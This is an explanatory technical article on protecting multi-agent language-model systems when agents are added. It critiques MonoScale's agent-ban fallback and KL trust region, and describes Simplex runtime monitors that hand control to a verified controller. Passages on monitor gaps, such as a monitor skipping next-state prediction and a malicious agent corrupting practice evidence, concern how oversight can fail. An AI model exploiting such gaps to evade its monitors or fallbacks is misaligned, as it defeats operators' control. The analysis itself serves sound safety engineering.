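# Fallbacks that disable new agents, and trust-region limits on behavioural change

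## What a fallback and a trust region each do

A multi-agent system divides a task among several programs, called agents, each with its own job. In systems that run on language models, a router usually splits the task into pieces and assigns each piece to an agent. The agents it can currently choose from are its agent pool. Builders add, retrain or replace agents to make the system more capable, but these changes sometimes make it worse. Two protections against this are the fallback and the trust region. A fallback returns the system to behaviour that already worked, for instance by disabling the new agent. A trust region limits how much a single update may change the system's behaviour.

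### How a larger pool can do worse

In *MonoScale*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested routers on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that take web searches, file reading and several steps to answer. A router running on the language model Qwen3-30B got 76 questions right with seven agents in its pool, but 70 with ten. The three added agents (one for reasoning, one for images, one for video and audio) all worked normally.

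A difference of six questions out of 165 could be luck, and the paper's tables cover only pools of three, five, seven and ten agents, so they don't isolate the effect of the tenth. The problem is clearer with a stronger router, Gemini-3-Pro, which had 108 right answers with five agents, 87 with seven and 95 with ten.

Adding agents can lower the score even though the best achievable score cannot fall, since any plan that uses only the first seven agents is still available when there are ten. The router starts using the new agents before it has learned when they fail. It receives a description of each agent and a list of tools, but no record of errors. In the ten-agent pool, two agents are for web search, two for documents and two for code, and the descriptions give little help in choosing between them. One bad assignment early in a chain of steps can spoil every later step.

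There is decent evidence that missing information causes much of the damage. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose among eight language models for each of 2,919 coding tasks. The average score was 41.41. Labelling each task with its type of coding made no real difference (41.18). Adding a table of how each model had scored on each type, compiled from 7,080 other tasks, raised the average to 47.74. A perfect choice for every task would have scored 57.00, so the table closed about two fifths of the gap. Always picking the table's best model for the task's type scored 47.50, so the router's own reasoning added almost nothing to the table.

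Having more options can also make a model choose worse. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) gave a model libraries of 5 to 200 skills, each a packaged set of instructions for one kind of job. The model chose well up to a certain library size and much worse beyond it, and similarity between skills caused much of the decline. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes a similar effect in only some configurations when a library grows from 100 tools to 500.

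Showing a model too few tools can also hurt its performance. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), a single displayed tool was the right one for only 65.0% of requests. Displaying five tools gave the best overall result, with the model selecting the right tool 73.3% of the time, although displaying one worked better on easy requests (100.0% against 94.9%). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams of agents performed between 80.8% better and 70.0% worse than a single agent, depending on the task. Builders cannot assume that a new agent will help, so they want a way to limit the damage when it does not.

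### Policy, baseline, return and advantage

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the GAIA router, the situation is a question and the action is a plan for which agents do which pieces. The baseline is the behaviour already in use, which operators can return to because they know its performance well enough. In this case, the baseline is the seven-agent router, which answered 76 questions correctly.

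The return is the total reward a policy collects. On GAIA, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In longer tasks, rewards arrive over many steps, and each step of delay usually multiplies a reward's weight by a factor gamma (γ) below 1.

The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same situation. Suppose the router uses two plans equally often on some type of question. Plan A is right 80% of the time and plan B 40%, so the router averages 60%. Plan A's advantage is +0.2 and plan B's is −0.2. If the router shifts from 50/50 to 60/40 in favour of A, its average rises to 64%.

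### Why one protection does not supply the other

A fallback controls whether the new agent acts at all. A trust region is the set of policies that are close enough to the current one, by a stated measure, and the updated policy must come from this set.

A fallback alone does not limit how much behaviour can change before it triggers. For example, operators might try a tenth agent on fifty questions, like the result and leave it on, planning to ban it if the weekly score drops. The router could then send nine tenths of its work to the new agent the next day, and the ban would come only after the damage had shown up in the scores.

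A trust region alone has the opposite gap, because it can slow a decline but not reverse it. *TeamTR* (2026) presents a method for training a team of agents and tests it on three language models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Partway through training, the experimenters replaced the smallest model with a newer one of 8 billion parameters. A direct swap cut the team's score on the mathematics test AIME24 by 18%, even though the replacement was larger. The drop largely disappeared when they first trained the new model on 500 sample prompts, until a measure of its behaviour came within a set limit. But none of the strategies in the comparison would restore the old agent if the new one proved a bad choice in the long run.

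Similarly, suppose a limit lets the router shift at most a tenth of its choices per update, and its estimates wrongly rank plan B above plan A. After five updates within the limit, the router goes from splitting its choices evenly to always using plan B, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

A fallback and a trust region can conflict. If an agent handles 40% of the work, switching it off changes 40% of the router's choices at once, which a limit of 10% per update would forbid. A design that combines the two has to specify which policy the limit is measured from. Shao and colleagues measure it from the policy with the new agent banned, so falling back counts as no change.

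### Measuring a change in behaviour

Total variation (TV) is the probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. For two distributions p and q over the same options,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

Total variation (TV) runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no option in common. For the shift from 50/50 to 60/40, it is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. For a single choice with a reward between 0 and 1, the average reward cannot change by more than the TV. A router that moves by 0.1 can therefore lose at most ten percentage points.

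The other common measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If p is the old 50/50 policy and q is the new 60/40 policy, this gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. KL is also zero when the distributions are equal, but it has no upper limit and is not symmetric.

The asymmetry of KL matters when an agent is added, because the old policy gives the new agent a probability of zero. Suppose the new policy gives it 20% of the work and reduces the other agents' shares proportionally. The KL from old to new is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The KL from new to old is infinite, because the formula divides by the old policy's zero. A limit on KL from new to old would therefore rule out giving any work to a new agent.

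Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

In the 60/40 case the right-hand side is 0.101, barely above the true value of 0.1. The bound is less tight for the new agent, at 0.33 against a true value of 0.2. In either case, a limit on KL also limits TV. Qi, Zhou and colleagues state the inequality in this form in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Schulman, Levine and colleagues use a looser version without the one half in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which would give 0.143 for the 60/40 case.

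### One choice or a sequence of choices

Shao and colleagues model the GAIA router's task as a contextual bandit problem. The router gets a question, picks one complete plan and receives a score for it. The next question comes from the same source whatever plan the router picked.

This makes a new policy easy to assess in advance. A surrogate objective is an estimate of a new policy's performance from data gathered under the old one. In a contextual bandit it takes the form

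$$J(\pi')=J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi'(y\mid x)\,A_\pi(x,y)\Big],$$

where J is average reward, π the old policy, π′ the new one, x a question, y a plan and A the advantage under the old policy. For plans A and B above, the sum is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, exactly the rise from 60% to 64%. The formula holds for changes of any size. With perfect knowledge of the advantages, the router could jump straight to the best plan for every question and would have no use for a trust region. In practice the advantages are estimates from a limited number of trials, and for a new agent there may be hardly any, so a large jump can rest on an error.

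A second problem in sequential decisions is that changing the policy also changes which situations arise. Better estimates do not remove this problem. The state distribution is how often each situation comes up under a given policy, usually with later steps weighted less. The surrogate objective used by Schulman and colleagues takes both the advantages and the state distribution from the old policy, so it does not account for any change in how often situations arise.

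An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. A router can either answer a question immediately, with a 50% chance of being right, or search first. After a search, it passes the results to a document agent, which always finds the answer, or a code agent, which never does. The current policy searches on 10% of questions and then picks the document agent 90% of the time, for a score of 0.54. The table compares a small and a large update to this policy, without discounting.

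| Policy | Searches | Picks document agent after a search | Surrogate estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10% | 90% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Small update | 20% | 80% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Large update | 100% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The surrogate gives the large update a very high score. It uses the old 90% success rate for searches, and it counts the bad choice after a search only for the 10% of questions that reached that choice before the update. After the update, every question reaches it, and four in five fail.

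The error in this example is the change in how often the router searches multiplied by the change in what it does afterwards, which is 0.1 × 0.1 for the small update and 0.9 × 0.7 for the large one. Making both changes ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller, which is the reason to use a trust region in sequential problems. Qi and colleagues describe the surrogate as a first-order approximation, meaning its value and slope are correct at the current policy but its accuracy is not guaranteed further away. Schulman and colleagues provide a separate bound for calculating how far an update can safely go.

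### Four questions for any such protection

A fallback is only as good as the behaviour it restores, so the previous version qualifies as a baseline only if somebody measured how it performed.

The new part might be judged on trial tasks, by live users or by a mathematical proof. There are often too few trial tasks to detect a small drop in accuracy. On fifty questions, a router that is right about 45% of the time has a standard error of seven percentage points, so a true drop of four points, about what the Qwen3 router lost, would be easy to miss.

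A trust-region limit may apply to one update or to the total drift from the baseline, and to the worst situation or the average over all situations. Even a limit of 0.01 on the average total variation (TV) distance permits a complete change of behaviour in one situation out of a hundred.

Many of these methods come with a guarantee of monotonic improvement, meaning that no update lowers expected performance. When the agent pool grows, the guarantee depends on non-interference, which requires that adding an agent not change the results of plans that don't use it. Banning the last three agents returns the Qwen3 router to its 76 right answers, apart from random variation, only if the other seven still work as they did. As Shao and colleagues acknowledge, this condition can fail for reasons unrelated to the new agents, for instance when an outside service that the old ones rely on changes or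 goes offline.

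## MonoScale: banning a new agent from a team of language models

MonoScale is a procedure for adding agents to a team one at a time. Shao and colleagues designed it for routers like the one they tested on GAIA. They prove that, under certain assumptions, adding an agent never lowers the team's expected performance. The proof depends on a fallback, an instruction that forbids the router from calling the new agent. MonoScale also has a trust region, but the proof would work without it.

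### How the router learns about a new agent

The router is a language model with frozen weights, and only its memory changes. The memory is a text of limited length that the router reads along with each question and the list of available agents, so editing it changes the router's policy.

Each agent has an agent card, a short description of its abilities, tools and known behaviour. When a new agent joins, a task generator reads its card and the existing agents' cards, then writes practice tasks. A planner proposes a task, an executor tries it with the current team, and a validator checks that the task has a definite solution and helps show where the new agent works or fails. This produces about 50 tasks for each new agent.

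The router then attempts every task four times with its old memory. Shao and colleagues discard the tasks that fail in all four runs. A language model turns the runs on the remaining tasks into lessons, using successful runs to identify when to call the new agent and failed runs to identify when to avoid it. Each lesson is a structured note that describes a kind of task, lists things to do and not to do, and names agents to prefer or avoid.

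In one example, the answer to a question depends on whether a scientific paper is about diamond or about the silicon nanocrystals used to study it. A router with ten agents and no memory asked the search agent to verify the answer. The search agent found more text mentioning silicon nanocrystals, and the team answered wrongly. With MonoScale, the router's memory contained a note that the image agent can read figures inside a PDF. The router sent that agent the figures, which showed columns of diamond with silicon only on the surface, and the team answered correctly.

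The lessons go into a set of candidate memories. A consistency check rejects any candidate that contradicts the existing notes beyond repair. Shao and colleagues call this check a semantic trust region, although it compares texts rather than behaviour. They then add one more candidate, the old memory plus a rule against calling the new agent. The final step considers only candidates whose policies have a KL divergence of at most δ from the policy with the new agent banned, and selects the one with the highest estimated performance.

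### The conservative lift and the proof

A new agent makes new plans possible, and the old policy has no probabilities for them. The conservative lift fills this gap in the most cautious way:

$$\pi^{\uparrow}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x) & \text{if plan } y \text{ uses only old agents,}\\ 0 & \text{if plan } y \text{ uses the new agent.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a router for seven agents chose plan A for 60% of questions of some type and plan B for the other 40%. When an eighth agent joins, the lift keeps those percentages and gives 0% to every plan that uses the new agent.

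According to the paper's Theorem 4.3, expected performance never falls when an agent is added, provided two assumptions hold. The first is non-interference, which here also requires that the questions still come from the same source. The second is that the ban reproduces the lift exactly. The proof has five steps.

1. The lift performs as well as the old policy did before the addition, because it picks the same plans equally often and they earn the same rewards.
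2. The ban is among the candidates, and it meets the KL limit because its divergence from itself is zero.
3. The final step selects the candidate with the highest surrogate objective, so the selected memory scores at least as high as the ban.
4. In a contextual bandit the surrogate objective equals true expected performance.
5. The selected memory therefore performs at least as well as the ban, which performs as well as the old policy.

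The KL limit appears only in step 2, which requires only that the limit not exclude the ban. Without a limit, the ban would still be a candidate and the other steps would still hold. The limit could even exclude the best candidate. Shao and colleagues describe the KL formulation as "the analytical tool that certifies stability", but in their own proof stability depends on the ban. Their pseudocode, Algorithm 1, also reverts to the ban if no candidate meets the limit, which can never happen because the ban always meets it.

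A KL limit could be useful when performance has to be estimated. Even if all 200 practice runs were independent, the estimate for a router that is right half the time would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Picking the highest of several such estimates favours candidates that got lucky. The KL limit would cap the resulting loss. By Pinsker's inequality, a δ of 0.01 keeps true performance within about 7 points of performance under the ban, and a δ of 0.1 keeps it within about 22. This guarantee is much weaker than monotonic improvement.

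More runs would not fix every error in the estimate, because the practice tasks deliberately over-represent situations that involve the new agent. Shao and colleagues treat these tasks as a practical stand-in for real questions, but the theorem covers only performance on real questions.

### How much work the limit allows a new agent

Shao and colleagues give no value for δ, and the following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose the new policy gives a share p of its choices to plans that use the new agent, and shrinks the probability of every old plan by the factor 1 − p. The KL divergence from the lift to the new policy is

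$$\sum_y \pi^{\uparrow}(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi^{\uparrow}(y\mid x)}{(1-p)\,\pi^{\uparrow}(y\mid x)}=-\ln(1-p).$$

No other way of giving the new agent a share p of the work counts as a smaller change. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows the new agent about 1% of the work, and a limit of 0.1 allows about 9.5%. Giving it half the work would require a limit of 0.69.

Because the limit applies to the average over all questions, the router can concentrate the new agent's share on one type of task. If one question in twenty involves audio, a limit of 0.1 lets the router send a new audio agent 86% of those questions, and a limit of 0.01 lets it send 18%. It can never send all of them, because the old plans would then have probability zero on audio questions, making the KL infinite. Sending 99% would give an average KL of 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23, which is above both limits.

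A tight KL limit would reject a memory that made the router switch agents completely, but MonoScale's best lessons call for such a switch. For example, a note that the image agent should handle figures is most useful when the router follows it every time. Reversing the direction of the KL would not help, since that version rules out the new agent entirely.

The paper is also inconsistent about what to do when no candidate meets the limit. Algorithm 1 returns the ban, but section 3.2 returns the old memory and calls this a conservative no-update step. That step is not conservative, because the old memory contains no notes on the new agent, yet the router now has that agent's card and can call it. MonoScale is meant to prevent this kind of unprepared expansion. Section 3.2 also measures KL from the old memory. If the router with that memory would ever call the new agent, its divergence from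 the ban is infinite, so the limit excludes the ban that Algorithm 1 falls back on. Only the version in Algorithm 1 fits the proof.

### Accuracy as the pool grows

The table gives the percentage of the 165 GAIA questions that each team answered correctly.

| Router | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B with MonoScale | 44.84 | 47.27 | 49.09 | 55.15 |
| Qwen3-30B without it | 44.84 | 43.64 | 46.06 | 42.42 |
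| DeepSeek-V3.2 without it | 51.52 | 55.76 | 54.55 | 49.09 |
| Gemini-3-Pro without it | 60.61 | 65.45 | 52.73 | 57.58 |

Each score has a standard error of about 4 points. If we treat the scores as independent, two of them must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With ten agents, the router scores 12.7 points higher with MonoScale than without it, which is above that threshold. MonoScale's 10.3-point rise from three agents to ten is just below it, although a question-by-question comparison would probably be more sensitive, since every team answered the same questions.

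Gemini-3-Pro's fall of 12.7 points between five and seven agents also passes, though it is the largest fall in the table and some of its size may be luck. DeepSeek's decline of 6.7 points from five agents to ten does not pass, and neither does the plain Qwen3 router's smaller decline. The evidence in this experiment that larger pools can cause collapse therefore rests mainly on one router.

Shao and colleagues also ran MonoScale with three random seeds on 40 of the questions, and the scores had standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.9 points. Repeated runs on the same questions therefore give similar results, but this doesn't show how the teams would do on other questions.

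On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, accuracy rose from 11.60% with three agents to 19.90% with ten. The percentages suggest a test of about 500 questions, which would make the gain far larger than chance would produce. But Shao and colleagues list no score on this exam for a router that received the extra agents without the memory, so much of the gain may come from the new agents themselves. Adding ten more agents, all running on Gemini-2.5-Pro, raised accuracy to 23.4%, a gain small enough to be chance.

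A test with a different router gives better evidence that the memory holds real knowledge about the agents. Shao and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the notes written for Qwen3, unchanged. Its accuracy on GAIA rose from 49.1% with three agents to 58.8% with ten, compared with 62.4% when it used notes from its own practice runs.

In another experiment, four of the ten agents were faulty. The search expert's tools always returned errors, the code agent had an exaggerated description but couldn't run code, the document agent couldn't read documents, and the multimedia agent lacked the video tools listed in its description. Gemini-3-Pro without a memory lost accuracy sharply as the pool grew, while Qwen3 with MonoScale held steady and improved slightly. These faults are very easy to discover because they appear on nearly every relevant call. An agent that failed on average once in 200 calls would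 have a 37% chance of completing 200 practice runs without a failure.

### Whether the fallback contributed to the gains

Shao and colleagues do not report how often the selection step resulted in the ban. Their experiments removed the lessons from failed runs and the tailoring of practice tasks to the new agent, but none removed the ban or the KL limit while keeping the rest.

Without the lessons from failures, accuracy with ten agents was 40.0%, about 15 points below the full method and slightly below the router with no memory. Lessons about when to use an agent seem to help little without lessons about when to avoid it. Generic practice tasks gave 48.5% with ten agents, against 55.2% for tailored ones, a difference that chance could explain. With five and seven agents, the generic tasks gave slightly higher accuracy.

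The version without negative lessons also raises a doubt about the fallback. It scored 50.9% with seven agents, then lost 11 points over the next three additions, about the largest drop that chance could plausibly produce. If the ban was still among the candidates, the selection step should have chosen it and kept accuracy near 50.9%. Perhaps the experimenters removed the ban along with the other negative rules, or perhaps the practice tasks gave a badly misleading estimate. Either way, the GAIA gains are evidence for the lessons but provide very little evidence about whether the two protections work.

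The full method's results show signs of the same weakness. Accuracy fell from 47.3% with five agents to 46.1% with six. That difference is two questions, well within chance, but Shao and colleagues examined the failures and attributed most of them to a cap on tool calls. With more agents to choose from, the router split questions into smaller pieces and ran out of calls before reaching an answer.

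They reply that the theorem covers expected performance, so a single measured score may still fall. That is correct, but excessive splitting is a systematic fault, and it lowers expected performance whenever its harm outweighs the new agent's benefits. The selection step could not detect this because the budget never ran short in the practice tasks.

Adding an agent costs about $19.50 at DeepSeek's prices and takes 10 to 15 minutes. Shao and colleagues estimate that a full evaluation costs about $50. An operator could therefore check a new agent on a full test set for a few times the price of the practice runs.

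### Do the old plans keep their results?

The ban is a safe fallback under the assumption of non-interference, which Shao and colleagues tested in two ways. They first took plans from before an expansion and compared the router's selections before and after it. The selections overlapped by more than 95%. This suggests that the router's behaviour changed little, but it does not directly test non-interference, which concerns the reward old plans receive, regardless of which plans the router chooses.

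An overlap of 95% is also compatible with a fair amount of change. If the figure counts single assignments and each question takes four, up to 19% of questions could have at least one different assignment.

In a second, more direct test, Shao and colleagues ran the same fixed plans on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam before and after an expansion. The plans produced 19 correct answers before and 21 after. Treated as independent samples, these results are compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points, nearly half the original score, to a gain of 13. Comparing the results question by question would narrow the range, but Shao and colleagues give only the totals. The test shows no sign of interference, but it could easily have missed a decline as large as plain Qwen3's on GAIA.

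The assumption is reasonable when the old agents stay unchanged and share nothing with the new one, but less so when agents share files, accounts or a limit on requests. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gives the example of adding a GitHub agent to a team that can already reach GitHub through a browser and a command line. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser leaves the command line on the old one, so agents can end up working from different versions of the same project. If the new agent alters shared files during its practice runs, banning it afterwards will not undo the changes.

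The theorem also assumes that the questions come from the same source after every expansion, but people who hear that an assistant now handles video will probably start asking it about videos. Banning the new agent would then restore the old policy but not the old success rate.

### Banning an agent in the prompt or removing it

Shao and colleagues describe the fallback in two ways. In one passage, the operator disables the new agent in the router's interface, for example by leaving it off the list. Elsewhere, the fallback is a sentence in the memory that forbids calling the new agent. They report that the router never selected an agent banned by such a sentence.

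That result confirms one of the lift's two conditions, that plans using the new agent have zero probability. The other is that the old plans keep their old probabilities. Taking the agent off the list meets this second condition almost by definition, since a frozen router then receives the same prompt as before. A written ban leaves the agent's card in the prompt and adds a rule about it, and this extra text could change how the router chooses among the old agents.

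Several experiments show that an option can influence a model's choices without being chosen. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list. They started with the correct option and its strongest rival, then added a third. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the log-odds between the original two by 0.20 to 0.23 after correction for random variation. That is enough to turn an even split into about 55/45.

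On a set of banking requests, adding an option changed Jev's top choice in 5 to 6% of cases for most kinds of option, and in 15% when the option paraphrased the wrong answer. Some of these changes would have happened on a repeat run without the added option. The effect was larger for a small Qwen model that read all the options in its prompt, as MonoScale's router reads its agent cards. Adding one option moved the Qwen model's log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, which would turn a 50/50 split into one between 67/33 and 75/25.

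None of this proves that a written ban lowers accuracy. Jev's accuracy hardly changed when Rajput and colleagues added one option, and the MonoScale proof would still hold if some plans changed, as long as the average reward did not fall. Someone still has to measure whether it falls, and counting calls to the banned agent does not show this.

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found a much more harmful effect. They asked six models 500 simple questions that needed no tool, with and without a related tool available. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For instance, it could identify an anemometer when it had no tools, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information.

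A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, still 35 points below its score with no tool. This is a good reason to doubt that a sentence in the prompt always cancels the effect of a listed tool. However, the instruction was not a ban, the models were answering questions rather than assigning them to agents, and two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were barely affected.

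Models can also be strongly inclined to use any tool they are given. In tests where every available tool was irrelevant, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* found that leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open-source models up to 37.5%. With a written ban, the router has to resist this tendency on every question, whereas it cannot call an agent that has been removed from its interface.

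Researchers have begun to name these effects. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses "distraction" for a change in an agent's selection after new tools are added to the pool. In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne use the title phrase for cases where adding a reasonable agent or tool makes the whole team perform worse.

The effect builds up in large pools. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) tested three models as a workplace assistant's catalogue grew from 10 agents to 110. On requests that did not name a tool, the models' F1 scores, which combine the share of selected tools that are suitable with the share of suitable tools selected, fell by 16 to 23 points. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because the average request had 1.6 suitable tools in the small catalogue and 3.2 in the large one, so the router had more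 to miss. But with GPT-5.4, the share of selected tools that were suitable also fell, from 68% to 60%.

When Gillespie and Perry showed the models only the 20 tools in the catalogue whose descriptions best matched each request, F1 recovered by 10 to 11 points. This suggests that leaving an agent off the list is useful even when the agent isn't completely banned.

Long lists of agents do not always lead to wrong choices, though. In *SSR* (2026), a model that saw the full list chose correctly for all 250 requests when the list had 10 or 100 agents, and for 97.6% when it had 500 or 1,000. Overlap between agents may explain some of the difference, since Gillespie and Perry's catalogue included several email clients and project trackers that did nearly the same job.

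Removing the agent from the interface is the better fallback. A written rule is more useful for partial restrictions, such as letting the document agent write files but not read them. One of the four faulty agents in the GAIA experiment needed that kind of rule.

### What the practice tasks can miss

Shao and colleagues discard every task that fails in all four runs, to remove unsolvable or very noisy tasks, but this creates a bias of its own. The validator has already checked that each task has a solution, so four failures in a row may well mean that the router keeps sending the task to the wrong agent. If the router keeps sending a new agent a certain kind of task and the agent always fails at it, discarding those tasks removes the strongest evidence for banning the agent.

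This bias can be large. Suppose the team succeeds 90% of the time on half of the practice tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. The filter keeps nearly all of the easy tasks but only 34% of the hard ones, which raises the average success rate to about 70%. A candidate that keeps using the new agent could therefore look safe on the filtered tasks but do worse than the ban on real questions. Operators could avoid this by rerunning the discarded tasks with the new agent disabled and keeping those that the old team can solve.

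An important strength of MonoScale is that it runs practice tasks with the whole team. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that pass their tests individually can still fail together. They recommend testing the complete system as it will be deployed. They also point out that agents and the links between them may change after deployment. MonoScale, however, collects its evidence only once, when an agent joins.

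In a summary for general readers, Shao and colleagues write that expected performance "can never drop merely because a specialist was added". This claim is too strong for their system, which selects memories by their results on about 50 invented tasks. They are more careful in the paper itself, where they call MonoScale "not a complete safety solution" and warn that a malicious agent could corrupt the evidence from the practice runs. They advise operators to isolate new agents, restrict their permissions, test them for security problems and watch for unusual routing.

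New agents need monitoring because MonoScale does not repeat the comparison with the ban after the selection. An agent that performs well at first and deteriorates a month later therefore remains available. The memory is ordinary text, so an operator can add the ban by hand at any time, but someone has to notice the decline first.

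## The Simplex architecture: handing control back to a verified controller

MonoScale's ban restores a team of agents with measured performance. Control engineers have used a similar fallback since the 1990s, but theirs returns a machine to a baseline backed by a mathematical proof. A controller is a program that reads sensors and sets motors or valves many times a second, so it is a policy for a machine. Shutting down a factory to install a better controller is expensive, and a faulty replacement can do damage. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues described a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for replacing a controller while the machine runs. They demonstrated it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998) on a process that deposits thin films during chip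 manufacturing.

### A new controller, a verified one and a monitor

A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. The new controller normally runs the machine. The verified controller is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe. The monitor checks the machine at regular intervals and hands control to the verified controller when the machine is close to an unsafe state.

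Lui Sha, one of the four engineers behind the 1998 work, generalised the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting example. A fast but unverified program is allowed to rearrange a list but not change its items. A single pass then checks whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct however many errors the fast program contains.

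Physical machines rarely allow such a check, because nobody can say whether a single steering command is correct. Sha's monitor instead allows any command that leaves the machine in a state the verified controller can handle. He gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws with more than 25 years of service on the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

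### Switching while recovery is still possible

Consider a car that approaches a wall at 20 m/s. The verified controller only brakes, at 5 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. A monitor that checks every 0.1 s lets the car travel 2 m between checks, so it must be set to switch at 42 m. If it were set to 40 m, it might not switch until the car was 38 m away, and the car would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

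Even 42 m is enough only if the car does not speed up between checks. If the new controller can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could reach 20.3 m/s before the next check, and the safe distance rises to 43.2 m. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst that the new controller could do between checks.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the verified controller can still bring the machine to safety. For this car, a state is a distance d and a speed v, and the region contains every state with d ≥ v²/10. The monitor switches to the verified controller before the car can leave the region. At constant speed, it switches at a distance of v²/10 + 0.1v, which is 42 m at 20 m/s and 11 m at 10 m/s.

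The region also depends on the machine. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 80 m, and a monitor set to 42 m would switch far too late. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, addresses this weakness in the original Simplex design, which may stop working if a physical failure changes how the machine responds.

### Computing the recoverable region

Few machines have a formula as simple as the car's. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods.

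One method uses a Lyapunov function, which behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the verified controller is in charge. If V falls throughout a region bounded by a fixed value of V, the machine cannot leave that region, because V would have to rise. A common choice is

$$V(x)=x^{\mathsf T}Px,$$

where x lists the machine's deviations from its target and the matrix P weights them. If the machine under the verified controller follows the linear equation dx/dt = Ax, engineers choose a positive-definite matrix Q and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. V then falls at the rate xᵀQx. The resulting region is an ellipsoid, and the monitor needs only a few multiplications to tell whether a state is inside it. The true recoverable region usually has a more complicated shape, so the ellipsoid leaves out many states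 that are actually safe.

Reachability analysis instead calculates every state the machine could reach from a starting set, step by step. If all paths end inside an ellipsoid already known to be safe, the starting set is recoverable too. The calculation is slow, and its errors accumulate because each step encloses the true set in a slightly larger one.

Before the machine starts, Jäger and colleagues prove a small core region safe with a method related to Lyapunov's, then extend that region with reachability analysis. They also prepare several verified controllers, so the monitor can choose the one best suited to the situation. On a wheeled robot, the monitor's decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

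### Neural networks inside Simplex

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a neural network as the new controller on two real machines. In both, a single chip ran two isolated systems, one for the network and one for the monitor and the verified controller, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not disable the fallback.

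One machine was a pendulum that had to balance upright on the end of a motorised arm. The network had 769 parameters and learned in simulation. The verified controller multiplied the four deviations (two angles and two speeds) by fixed numbers. Every 2 ms, the monitor computed xᵀPx. It switched to the verified controller when the result reached 1 and back to the network when the result fell below 0.1. At 0.1, the deviations are about a third as large as at the boundary. In the run Nesti and colleagues show, a push sends the pendulum towards a fall, the verified controller steadies it, and the network resumes control.

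The monitor also switched whenever the network's command arrived late. The slowest of 10,000 cycles took 3.976 ms, just inside the 4 ms limit.

For a full guarantee, the monitor must check the predicted next state, for the same reason the car needs its extra 2 m. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time. They argue that the true recoverable region is much larger than their ellipsoid, and they never saw the pendulum leave that region in their tests. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the machine's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable state. These results suggest that failure is unlikely, but they don't prove that it is impossible.

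The other machine was a four-wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. It drove down a 20-metre corridor with two turns while a laser scanner measured distances ten times a second. The monitor used three zones around the rover. It capped the speed at 1.5 m/s if an obstacle was in the outer zone and at 1 m/s if one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The engineers set these zones by experiment rather than by calculating a recoverable region.

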